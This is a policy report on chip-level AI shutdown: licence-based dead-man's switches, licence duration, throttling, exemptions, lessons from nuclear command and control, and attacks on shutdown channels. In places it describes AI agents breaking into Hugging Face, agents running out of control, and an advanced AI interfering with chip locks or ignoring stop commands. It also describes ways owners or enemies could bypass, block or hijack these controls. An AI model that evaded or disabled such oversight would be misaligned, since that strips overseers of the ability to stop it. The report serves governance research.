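No working chip is publicly known to use Petrie's design. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware, and classed off-switches inside chips as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites one estimate that controls of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be present in enough of the chips in use.

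A weaker version might come sooner. Petrie (2024) estimated in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that manufacturers could add licensing to some existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, the software built into a device. No manufacturer is known to have done so.

Some related products and demonstrations exist. Intel sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that the basic idea is commercially practical. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and a partner have demonstrated a way to run a valuable model on an untrusted customer's computers. One of their aims is an off-switch that the customer can't remove.

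The closest thing to new hardware takes the opposite approach and shuts chips down on command, so the chips would keep running if an enemy destroyed the monitor that sends the command. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Forzani (2026) designed a circuit that disables or slows a chip when an outside monitor sends it a signed message. Forzani tested the circuit in design code for two graphics processors, not on a manufactured chip. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a millionth of a second at the speed of a modern AI chip.

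American lawmakers are more interested in locating chips than in switching them off. In November 2026, Congress was considering adding the Chip Security Act to its annual defence bill. The act would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips, which would make smuggling harder. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia told a sponsor of the bill it could do this. The bill does not require a kill switch, according to a clause quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill.

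### Losing the keys, the connection or the power

Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. Each chip accepts only signatures that match the public key in its circuits, and nobody can change that key after manufacture. A company can eventually rebuild a bombed data centre and restart any surviving machines, but if it lost the signing keys, it would have to replace every chip, even in undamaged machines.

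Petrie's remedy is to keep several encrypted backups of the keys in widely separated places, inside tamper-resistant devices and behind strong physical security. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key. This would also help if a key were destroyed.

Backup keys prevent a permanent loss, but they can't be used to issue licences until trained staff connect them to equipment that can receive requests and return licences. If, as one of Petrie's calculations assumes, there are a million chips with 1,000 locks each, and each lock needs two licences a day, a reserve centre would have to produce two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 every second.

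Cutting communications would also stop new licences from reaching the chips. Petrie recommends making licences last for days, to give engineers time to restore the connection, and setting up emergency delivery routes such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want licensing as part of a global "pause button" for AI. They expect it to work even at sites with no internet connection, with licences delivered on physical media.

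Couriers could probably carry enough data. Petrie puts the size of the random numbers at about 10 kilobytes, apparently for each chip, so a site with 100,000 chips would have to send about one gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. But the courier would have to take the numbers to a working authorizer and bring new licences back before the old ones expired.

In Petrie's design, long licences do not protect against a power cut, because a chip's allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on. If an enemy knocked out the signing centre and then cut a data centre's power, even for a minute, the chips there would stop and stay stopped after the power returned.

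Batteries and generators would prevent some of these resets, but an enemy can hit them too. Even without an attack, any chip that engineers restarted during a licensing outage would be unusable until the outage ended. A power cut could also make the licences on the courier's memory stick useless, since the restarted chips would presumably generate new random numbers that the licences would not match.

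Petrie's earlier firmware design would cope better with power cuts, because a chip could store several licences in advance. A power cut would erase what remained of the licence in use, but the chip could then start on the next one. An army would want such a reserve, but an owner could also use it to keep running the chip after a regulator had stopped issuing licences. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators ask for proof that owners have used their old licences before issuing new ones. In the later design, a chip can't store licences for future use, because nobody can sign a licence for a random number that the chip hasn't generated yet.

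### How long should a licence last?

Suppose a chip's licence is renewed every r, and each renewal restores a full allowance that lasts for a time L. The chip has L left just after a renewal and L − r left just before the next one, so if an enemy destroys the control centre, the chip stops between L − r and L later. The same is true if the centre is unharmed and the authorizer refuses to renew the licence. The time a country has to recover from an attack is therefore also the time a dangerous AI can keep running after the authorizer decides to stop it.

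| Licence | When chips stop | After an attack on the centre | If an AI agent is out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, renewed every 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | Barely time to switch to a reserve centre | It stops within the hour |
| Seven days, renewed daily | 6 to 7 days | Time to repair connections or send couriers | It could run for a week |
| Three months, renewed monthly | 2 to 3 months | Time to set up a new centre | It could run for three months |

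The three-month case is similar to a proposal by Petrie and colleagues that chips should stop unless their owners regularly install updated firmware.

If licences last one hour, even a minor outage, such as Utels's two-hour outage in Kyiv, could stop every chip. Seven-day licences would have outlasted both that outage and Amazon's fault of October 2025. They would have expired before Britain replaced its Ventnor radar station in 1940, which took about eleven days, though a reserve signing centre should be quicker to set up than a radar station.

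Seven-day licences look much worse in an emergency. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have given a day's warning about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If refusing to renew a licence had been the only way to stop them, that warning would have been enough with one-hour licences, but seven-day licences would probably have let the agents finish.

Short licences also make the control centre more important and harder to protect. Renewing licences every half-hour instead of twice a day would raise the load in Petrie's example from 23,000 signatures a second to more than 550,000. The centre would have to be larger and always online. A centre that issued weekly licences could be much smaller and could send them in batches from a secret location.

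Large jobs would fail sooner than these averages suggest. If 10,000 chips with seven-day licences each renew daily at random times, the average chip lasts six and a half days after the centre is lost, but the first stops within seconds of six days. Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips working in step, so the job would halt when the first chip stopped, and engineers would have to restart it on the remaining chips. Operators could avoid this by renewing the licences for all the chips in a job at the same time.

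The calculation assumes chips work constantly. Petrie's allowance counts operations, so a chip that is busy only a tenth of the time would take 70 days to use a seven-day allowance. A hospital or army that lost its licence supply could therefore stop unimportant work and make its allowance last for weeks, provided it kept the idle chips powered on. But an agent that used its chips lightly could also run for longer than the authorizer intended.

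A licence that counted something else would set a firmer deadline. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, which track running time more closely. Its example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. O'Gara and colleagues list elapsed time and energy use as other options. A limit on elapsed time would stop every chip on schedule, but it would also rule out rationing.

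A country could combine the two kinds of shutdown. The control centre could send stop orders in emergencies, and seven-day licences could act as a backup. The agent would then keep running for up to a week only if the stop order failed, for instance because an enemy had destroyed the centre. It could still do harm in that week, but under shutdown on command alone it could keep running until someone found its machines and cut the power.

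### Slowing chips instead of stopping them

Designers could make a dead-man's switch less severe by having chips slow down instead of stopping when their licences expire. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an expired chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. A company with 100,000 chips would still have the equivalent of about 1,000 at full speed, which could be enough to serve many customers or keep a dangerous agent working. A hospital with ten chips would have the equivalent of a tenth of one. Because every owner takes the same percentage cut, those with the most chips keep the most computing power, and a government could prepare for an outage by buying more chips.

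In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted the chip's access to its own memory, which slowed AI work by up to 80%. Some restrictions mainly slowed the model's reading of requests, while others mainly slowed its writing of answers. Ma and Forzani prefer this to shutting down the whole chip, which they call a single point of failure that also disrupts unrelated work. A slowed AI has to take longer or use a weaker model, and either gives people more time to investigate.

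These limits were designed for an authority or a monitor to switch on, but a manufacturer could also make them take effect when a licence expired. An enemy who destroyed the licensing centre would then remove up to 80% of the country's licensed AI capacity instead of all of it, which is still a large gain from attacking one building.

### Exempting hospitals and air defence

Some work could also be allowed to continue without a licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent minimum of permitted computing, which they compare to a bill of rights. It could allow any work on groups of chips too small to be dangerous, as well as specific models that an authority had signed as safe. A hospital's scan-reading model could then keep running however long the control centre was out of action.

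A chip can check which model it is running, but not what the model is being used for. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, points out that it would be hard for a chip to detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. If a general-purpose model were exempted so that hospitals could use it, the exemption would therefore also cover an army that used the model to plan attacks. Exempting only narrow medical models would be safer. Air defence is harder to separate from attack, because software that tracks aircraft for defenders could also help attackers.

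Petrie and colleagues see two other dangers. Under a treaty, a government that could sign its own exemptions might exempt whatever it liked. And no one could withdraw a permanent exemption if the model later turned out to be dangerous.

Exemptions might also depend on what the chips are for. The companion report considers requiring licences for chips used to develop new AI, while letting chips that serve customers fall back on a list of permitted work. Losing the control centre would then stop new development but leave hospitals with the models they already had. This would suit people whose main fear is that someone will build a superintelligence. It would do less to stop an agent already out of control, because the chips serving customers would keep running the agent if it used a permitted model.

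Armies may not wait for an exemption. According to the companion report, it is an open question how to stop a country from replacing the licensed chips in its weapons with unrestricted ones if war breaks out. If nobody can prevent this, an exemption for air defence might only formalise what armies would do anyway.

### Longer licences in wartime

A government could also issue longer licences when war seems likely. Petrie and colleagues want the interval between required firmware updates to be adjustable for similar reasons. Extending licences from seven days to three months would give engineers far more time to recover from a strike.

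Extending chip licences in a crisis would also weaken control over AI when governments might be most tempted to take risks with it. A government could declare a crisis to free its own developers from supervision for three months. The authorizer could not reliably revoke the licences, because an owner who wanted to keep its chips running could block the cancellation. Shorter extensions, or extensions only for chips doing essential work, would reduce this danger.

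If several countries had to approve the licences, a war between them could stop everyone's chips. The companion report proposes requiring fewer signatures to extend existing permissions than to approve new ones. If one signature were enough for an extension, a country could secretly keep its own chips running under old rules after the others had agreed on stricter ones. If a majority had to sign, two countries out of three could refuse until the third gave them what they wanted.

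Wartime licences also have to reach the chips before the first strike. Iran saw American forces gathering in early 2026 and had time to prepare, but many attackers try to give no such warning. A surprise attack would hit the control centre while the chips still had peacetime licences, so even those need to last long enough for a reserve centre to take over.

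## How do nuclear powers plan to keep control if headquarters are destroyed?

Nuclear powers rely on backup headquarters, several ways of sending orders, and advance arrangements for who may act if the leaders are dead. They have worked on these measures since the 1950s, so there is a long record of each one's drawbacks.

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never work otherwise. In US Senate testimony titled *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) calls this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. If junior officers have the authority and the means to fire, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a confused or disobedient officer is also more likely to fire without orders.

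A country that worries only about accidents can end up with weapons it can't use. An enemy who believes one strike would leave those weapons unusable has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. Feaver doubts that any solution is permanent, since the right balance between preventing accidents and keeping weapons usable changes with technology and the enemy.

### How few strikes could disable American command?

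Pentagon studies found American command and control vulnerable as early as 1960, when one described it as "fragmented, inelastic, fragile". Another in 1971 found that a small part of the Soviet arsenal could disable it. In 1978 a scientific panel concluded that a president caught in Washington could command the forces until the warheads landed or try to escape, but not both. All three were secret, but the official history that quotes them appears in *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012).

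The public debate began in 1981. John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution estimated in "Nuclear Decapitation" that fewer than 100 well-aimed warheads could leave American commanders unable to coordinate their forces, and that 50 would probably be enough. The Australian strategist Desmond Ball similarly argued in "Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?" that control would break down after several tens of explosions.

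A count of targets makes these numbers plausible. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study for Congress, listed 13 missile-warning radar sites, three national command centres, 15 command posts for senior nuclear commanders and eight large transmitters for reaching submarines and missile crews. That makes 39 targets, including the president's command aircraft. Two warheads for each would come to 78, and the Soviet Union had thousands. The list was short partly because the Pentagon had saved money in peacetime by merging functions into fewer installations.

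Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) focuses more on alerts. American and Soviet forces watched each other so closely that a precaution on one side could prompt a larger one on the other. At the highest levels of alert, many officers would have the means to fire. Bracken thought the president would then serve more as a safety catch than as a trigger, so killing the president would remove a restraint on those officers.

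Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, concluded in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that the weakness of American command ruled out effective retaliation and invited the Soviet Union to strike first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panic at the Pentagon*, he apparently came to a similar conclusion in a report for Congress, which the Pentagon then classified so highly that he could no longer read it.

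### Was the danger exaggerated?

Some who studied the problem disagreed with Blair. *Managing Nuclear Operations* (1987), a large volume that Steinbruner edited with Ashton Carter and Charles Zraket, includes Carter's assessment of how vulnerable the command system was. Paul Davis, a nuclear analyst at the Pentagon during the Cold War, thinks the most credible view at the time was that America could be sure of retaliating massively, though a surprise attack might make the retaliation less coordinated (*What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, 2019).

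This is compatible with Steinbruner's estimate. He expected 50 warheads to destroy the ability to choose targets, hold some weapons back or stop, but he also expected some surviving bomber, submarine and missile crews to do enormous damage without central direction. Blair's claim is harder to reconcile with Carter's, and the evidence that might settle the disagreement is probably still secret.

Burr asks whether the Pentagon overstated Soviet abilities. Little is known about Soviet targeting plans, and American forces could have hunted the submarines best placed to hit Washington without warning. Officials who wanted money for command systems also had a reason to sound alarmed. Still, the warnings came from several different groups over two decades, and Soviet leaders feared the same kind of attack on their own headquarters.

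The warnings led to more funding. *A Historical Study of Strategic Connectivity* (Webb 1982), the official history that Burr published, records that President Reagan made command systems the top nuclear priority and raised their funding by 47%, though he listed them fourth in public. By 1980 warning satellites were detecting 96% of missile launches, up from about 60% two years earlier, and by 1981 the Strategic Air Command could send orders by satellite to 70% of its bombers.

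### Command posts that move

An aircraft in flight is much harder to hit than a bunker. From 1961 the Strategic Air Command kept at least one plane, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times with a general on board who could pass on launch orders. A separate fleet of converted Boeing 747s stood ready for the president. Carter (1985) explains in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* that these planes were safe once airborne but vulnerable on the runway, because a missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive within ten minutes.

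The airborne command posts also needed fuel and somewhere to land, and a nuclear war might have left neither. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can burn out electronics across a continent. Blair served in the Looking Glass unit in the early 1970s, and he recalls in *Mad Fiction* (2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, that nobody had much confidence the plane would survive such a pulse. A single explosion might therefore have disabled the airborne posts along with the ground stations they were meant to replace.

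Another option was to put headquarters deep underground. In 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed a command centre 3,500 feet below the Pentagon, deep enough to survive several direct hits from the largest bombs imaginable. The Pentagon never built it, partly because the military chiefs thought it too small, according to the National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013).

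Hamre and colleagues also examined command posts in trucks. Some would always be driving around in secret, and they would take over as the aircraft were forced down. A programme built around them would have cost $15.7 billion over ten years, 13% more than keeping the existing system. But a truck can hold only simple equipment. The sophisticated systems that let commanders change plans within minutes are expensive, so a country buys few of them, and they need a lot of maintenance. Hamre and colleagues concluded that fast response and long endurance required separate investments.

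### Getting the order through

A surviving commander still has to send orders to the weapons, so nuclear powers set up many communication links that would fail for different reasons. Bombs cut telephone lines, nuclear explosions disrupt some radio frequencies for hours, and satellites can fail without signals from the ground. Seawater blocks most radio waves, so the US Navy flew relay planes that trailed antennas several miles long to send orders to submarines.

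Some of the backup communication links were less independent than they looked. Six missiles in Missouri could carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. If the airborne command posts failed, these missiles were supposed to broadcast a recorded launch order from high above the earth. But Blair points out that the crews who fired them would normally have received the order from Looking Glass, one of those command posts, so the backup depended heavily on the system it was meant to replace.

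Extra links also give an enemy more ways to send false orders. In the 1990s a Pentagon investigation found that hackers could have taken over the main radio transmitter used to send launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected launch order. The Air Force did not do the same for its land-based missiles, because a delay might let an enemy destroy the missiles before they launched.

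### Firing before the warheads land

If headquarters might not survive an attack, one option is to order a launch before the attack arrives, which is called launch on warning. Soviet land-based missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive and submarine missiles less than half that, so a US president would have had only minutes to decide.

Launch on warning makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In 1979 a computer at the North American warning centre fed a forgotten training tape of a full Soviet attack to the main nuclear command posts. In 1980 a faulty component there generated more false warnings. Staff recognised both errors in time, and the 1980 data did not look like a plausible attack. Carter thought that a less obvious fault during a tense week could have caused more trouble.

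In 1985, Blair proposed strengthening command so that the country could wait before retaliating. His long-term goal was a delay of at least 24 hours, so that leaders could find out what had happened. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, also supports a delayed response, and Davis thinks that leaders could reasonably wait many hours after a surprise attack. Waiting requires leaders, communication links and weapons that survive the attack, so a sturdier headquarters can make both accidental and deliberate war less likely.

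### Locks that need a code

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the correct code. The United States fitted these locks to many weapons kept near possible battlefields, where an enemy or a mutinous ally might seize them. Engineers rate each lock by how long it would take to bypass, so the locks mainly delay a thief.

Code locks on nuclear weapons prevent unauthorized use, but they can also prevent an authorized launch. If everyone who knows the code dies, the weapon is useless, so more than one command post has to hold the code. The U.S. Air Force was slow to accept this tradeoff, and crews of its land-based missiles needed no unlocking code until 1977.

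Feaver describes a "paradox of control" that applies to locks and rules alike. The more tightly senior leaders restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to invent workarounds so they can still do their jobs. Leaders may not know about these workarounds, or may not understand how these affect the safeguards.

Another American safeguard balances the two aims more cleverly. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, and normally two crews must turn their keys to launch. If only one does, its "vote" starts a timer of at least half an hour, and the missiles launch when the time runs out unless another surviving crew vetoes it. A lone surviving crew can therefore carry out an order, but other surviving crews can stop a rogue one.

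### Authority given in advance

President Eisenhower approved written instructions that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack had killed him or cut him off. He said he was "very fearful of having written papers on this matter". The instructions were more secret than the war plans. Later presidents modified them but kept some in force for years.

President Kennedy's advisers wanted to end the practice because they feared it would lead to an unauthorised launch. Kennedy neither cancelled Eisenhower's letters nor signed new ones. General Thomas Power, who ran the Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, was certain that he could order a launch if he lost contact with Kennedy, and communications were poor during the crisis. The ambiguity may have suited the White House, but it left Power to decide what authority he had.

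Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that states that delegate launch authority early in a crisis make nuclear escalation more likely. Davis would ban advance delegation except at high alert. Neither delegating later nor Davis's ban would help against a surprise attack, which comes before anyone has raised the alert level.

Each new British prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The possible instructions reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, using the commander's own judgement and joining an ally's forces. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

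These letters of last resort work without a surviving headquarters or any communications. But the instructions may be years old and can't take account of how the war began. The commander also has to infer from silence that London has been destroyed, reportedly in part by checking whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. British submarine crews can fire without a code from shore, so only their discipline prevents them from acting too soon.

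### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders disliked giving generals the authority to launch. They built deep bunkers and a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the "dead hand", which would order retaliation if an attack had killed them. Perimeter entered service in 1985.

The fullest public account of Perimeter comes from Soviet officers who described the system after the Cold War, and the journalist David Hoffman drew on them for *The Dead Hand* (2009). In a crisis, the leadership would switch Perimeter on. If a small crew in a deep bunker then lost contact with the leadership and sensors showed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, the crew could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

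Sources disagree mainly about how much choice the crew had. Blair describes Perimeter as automating retaliation, while the Modern War Institute at West Point calls it semi-automated. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a version with no people in it, but that the leadership rejected it. The officers' detailed accounts support the view that the decision was left to humans, but a crew with orders to fire under those conditions might not have hesitated long.

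Perimeter's present condition is less certain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service, and the Modern War Institute reports that Russia has kept it. Outsiders can't check whether Russia has updated the sensors or given the crew new rules.

Perimeter may have made a launch on a false alarm less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway has less need to act on a doubtful warning. But a fault in the system could have started a war after the leaders had lost the ability to prevent one. North Korea seems to want the same assurance of retaliation. It announced in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

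### Could anyone order a nuclear war to stop?

Blair says the main American war plan could have been stopped after it had begun, although Schlosser wrote that it could not. All the forces and command posts kept special codes in the same safes as the launch codes, and a commander could have used them to set a time at which firing must end. Such an order could have prevented further launches, but it could not have recalled missiles already in flight.

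To end a nuclear war, someone had to be alive to send the order to stop, and the enemy had to stop as well. The United States and the Soviet Union both put their emergency hotline terminals in places certain to be targets. Carter also noted that American officials talked about attacking the Soviet leadership, the only people who could have agreed to a ceasefire. Iran's scattered commanders posed the same difficulty in 2026.

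Carter illustrated how easily a limited war could escape control. In his example, the Soviet Union launches a small attack, America sends a measured reply, and Soviet leaders understand it and stand down. This outcome depends on eight steps, including correct readings from sensors and correct guesses about the other side's intentions. If each step has a 90% chance of going as planned, the chance that they all do is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Carter chose the 90% arbitrarily, but even at 95% per step, the chance that all eight go as planned is only about 66%.

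### Conventional attacks on shared command systems

A country may damage an enemy's nuclear command without meaning to start a nuclear war. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this problem entanglement. American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles can also help intercept conventional ones, and some communications satellites carry orders for both nuclear and conventional forces, so an enemy in a conventional war would have good reason to attack them. The United States might take the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike and respond accordingly.

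In 2018 the US government tried to deter such attacks by threatening to consider a nuclear response. Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), called this a significant and unwelcome change and believed that Washington had never made the threat explicitly before. Russia's published doctrine similarly allows nuclear use after an attack on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to respond.

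Ukraine has tested that policy. In May 2024 its drones damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that detects incoming nuclear missiles, and American officials told Kyiv they were worried. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only partly reassuring. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. It would have had much more reason to do so if the United States had attacked the radar.

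AI could further entangle conventional and nuclear systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would help commanders understand events and decide faster. The Modern War Institute notes that the US government has said little about how much conventional systems that use AI will share parts with nuclear systems. An enemy that bombed a military AI control centre might therefore not know whether it was also interfering with nuclear warning.

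### Nuclear command today

After the Cold War the United States let much of its command equipment age and is now replacing it. The system has more than 250 parts on land, at sea, in the air and in space. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that modernising command, communications and early warning would cost about $79 billion over ten years. The Air Force has hired Sierra Nevada Corporation to replace the president's flying command posts for about $13 billion, and the Navy has ordered new planes to relay messages to its submarines.

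Newer equipment brings different risks. Davis warns that nuclear command increasingly depends on software too complex for anyone to check completely. He would put redundancy ahead of saving money and watch especially for faults that could disable several parts at once. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* places more emphasis on the danger from other countries, whose vulnerable command systems may lead them to take risky steps to protect their arsenals.

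### Which lessons apply to AI?

Nuclear command must be able to launch weapons after an attack, whereas AI shutdown must be able to stop a system that is already running and will, by default, keep running if no order arrives.

| System | With no order | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Stay in their silos | No retaliation |
| Bombers waiting near the target country | Return to base | No retaliation |
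| Perimeter, once switched on | Crew may launch if sensors report nuclear explosions | Launch by mistake |
| AI with shutdown on command | Keeps running | Nobody can stop it |
| AI with a dead-man's switch | Stops when its licence expires | Essential services fail |

A dead-man's switch on a chip shuts it down when signals from the centre stop. In effect, this is closer to the bombers, whose crews go home if they hear nothing, than to Perimeter, which also responds to silence but is designed to launch missiles. A mistaken shutdown can still kill people in a hospital, but engineers can restart the machines, so it is much safer to give someone advance authority to stop AI than to launch missiles.

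Nuclear locks are a poor model for controlling AI software because a stolen bomb still has its lock, while someone who copies a model onto unrestricted chips leaves the shutdown mechanism behind. Locks on the chips themselves are a closer match, but an advanced AI might try to interfere with them, which a warhead can't do. Even if the control centre survived an attack, it would fail if the AI had learned to ignore its commands.

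A spare AI control centre would cost far less than a flying command post, but the American experience suggests checking what it shares with the main centre. Two centres that send their orders through the same cloud company could fail together, as Looking Glass and the rockets in Missouri might have done.

Stop orders can also travel over very simple links. A digitally signed order might be about 100 bytes, or 800 bits, and would take 16 seconds to send at 50 bits a second. Supervising AI agents or issuing thousands of licences a second needs far more capacity. Designers could therefore give stop orders their own slow, sturdy links and accept that routine traffic may fail.

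Feaver's paradox of control probably applies even more strongly to AI than to nuclear weapons, because AI companies lose money whenever their machines stop. If licences kept expiring during minor faults, engineers would be tempted to bypass them, and the regulator might not find out until a real stop order failed.

Advice to wait applies less well to AI. A president whose missiles are safe on submarines loses little by taking a day to decide. An AI agent attacking other computers can do more damage every hour, so its supervisors may have to act on evidence far too weak to justify a nuclear launch.

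## Could an enemy trigger the shutdown itself?

An enemy could trigger a shutdown wherever machines carry out any order that looks valid. Anyone who can send such an order can disable many systems at once without bombing them or even finding them. This makes the shutdown channel, meaning the keys, software and communications that carry a stop order to the machines, a target in its own right. It becomes a more valuable target the better it works, because a channel that lets a government stop every AI data centre in the country within a minute would let anyone who stole access to it do the same.

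Some attacks would not require stolen keys. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to identify a false alarm, so an enemy who made the company's agents look dangerous for that long might get the staff to pause them. An enemy could also cause a real incident to provoke a lawful order under Lieu's bill, though a Secretary who guessed the motive could decline to issue one.

Stolen keys are most dangerous in a system that shuts chips down on command. In Petrie's dead-man's switch, the keys only sign licences, so a thief could keep chips running but couldn't stop them early. An enemy who wanted to stop the chips would have to block the licences, destroy the keys or tamper with the locks.

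Petrie warns that a saboteur might alter the locks while a company is designing or making the chips. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. If a saboteur had altered 1% of them, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. Petrie also suggests circuits that wipe a chip's allowance when they detect someone disturbing its voltage to get past the locks. An enemy able to disturb a site's power might set those circuits off on purpose.

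### The KA-SAT attack

No one is known to have hijacked an AI shutdown order in a war. The closest precedent is the attack on KA-SAT, a satellite network that supplied broadband to homes and businesses across Europe. The American company Viasat owned KA-SAT, and a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, Skylogic, ran the ground network.

Early on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a flood of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine began pushing other customers offline. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), an intruder had also broken into the trusted part of the network used to manage customers' equipment. From there, the intruder sent management commands to a large number of modems at once. Because the commands were legitimate, the modems executed them and overwrote data they needed to connect. Most of the losses outside Ukraine came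 within about 45 minutes.

The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. It hit most of the modems that had been active in Ukraine. Viasat found no sign that the intruder had touched the satellite or its ground stations. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia in May 2022. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited research centre, records that Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations.

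Accounts differ on how much the attack hurt Ukraine's army. The army used KA-SAT intensively, according to Vumetric's *Viasat shares details on KA-SAT satellite service cyberattack* (2022). Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters in March 2022 that the attack had caused "a really huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. In September he said the effect on the military had been small, because its units relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite link as a backup. His later account is more specific and probably closer to the truth, though Ukraine had reasons not to publicize a weakness.

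In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines that had nothing to do with the war. The turbines kept generating electricity because each could run on its own controller. If they had needed regular permission from a central office, the same attack could have stopped them.

Viasat says it largely stabilised the network within hours and fully stabilised it within several days, but customers waited longer. A factory reset could repair a modem, and some could be repaired over the air, but for many customers a new modem was quicker. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by 30 March, almost five weeks after the attack.

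A system for stopping AI could avoid some of these weaknesses. The modems accepted commands because of where they came from, so one break-in was enough. If each order also needs a signature from a key kept off the network, an intruder has to steal or misuse that key too. KA-SAT's management channel could also rewrite a modem's memory, which is why so many customers needed new equipment. An AI shutdown channel should be able to stop a model but not erase it. An intruder would ignore the rule in Lieu's bill about preserving a model's weights, so companies would need copies of the weights that the channel can't reach.

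Designers could also make shutdown orders take effect in batches. Suppose a country divides its data centres into 20 equal groups, and an order stops one group immediately and another every five minutes. If staff recognise a false order and cancel it after 12 minutes, three groups, or 15%, will have stopped. But a genuine order to stop everything would take 95 minutes to reach the last group. Letting the sender choose which group stops first would help if the sender knew where the dangerous system was running.

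### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's leading AI chips, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that a built-in way to disable chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The same family of chips also runs medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so an attack could cause damage well beyond AI.

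Nvidia also thinks a kill switch contradicts ordinary security practice. When researchers found the processor flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown, companies and governments hurried to remove them, so Nvidia considers it perverse to require a new flaw by law. Good security uses several layers of protection so that no one weakness can shut down a system. Nvidia accepts features such as a phone's remote wipe because they are optional and the owner controls them. It compares a compulsory switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

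The company has a commercial interest in this, since foreign customers may not buy chips that Washington can turn off. Its technical point about layers is still good, and Petrie's design shows why. Thousands of locks make it very hard to run a chip without permission, because a thief has to defeat most of them. But each added lock also makes an unwanted stop more likely, because a single lock that blocks the chip by mistake can spoil its work. If each lock has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of 10,000 locks will is about 1%.

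### How far does the Clipper comparison hold?

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls that the US National Security Agency designed and the government announced in 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Nvidia says this created a central weakness, that researchers found serious flaws, and that the backdoor undermined users' confidence. The government abandoned the project within a few years.

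People who favour chip controls can reply that a secret backdoor is different from a published mechanism that the owner can see working and that no single person can operate. Owners would see Petrie's off-switch because every licence would normally pass through them. Petrie also proposes a quorum, a minimum number of separate key-holders who must agree before an order takes effect, so one stolen or corrupted key would be useless by itself.

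This reply overstates the contrast with Clipper, which was also publicly known. Clipper had divided keys too, with two federal agencies each holding half of every chip's key. But its encryption method was secret until the government published it in 1998, so outsiders couldn't check the whole system before the government began promoting it. Anyone can look for mistakes in Petrie's design now.

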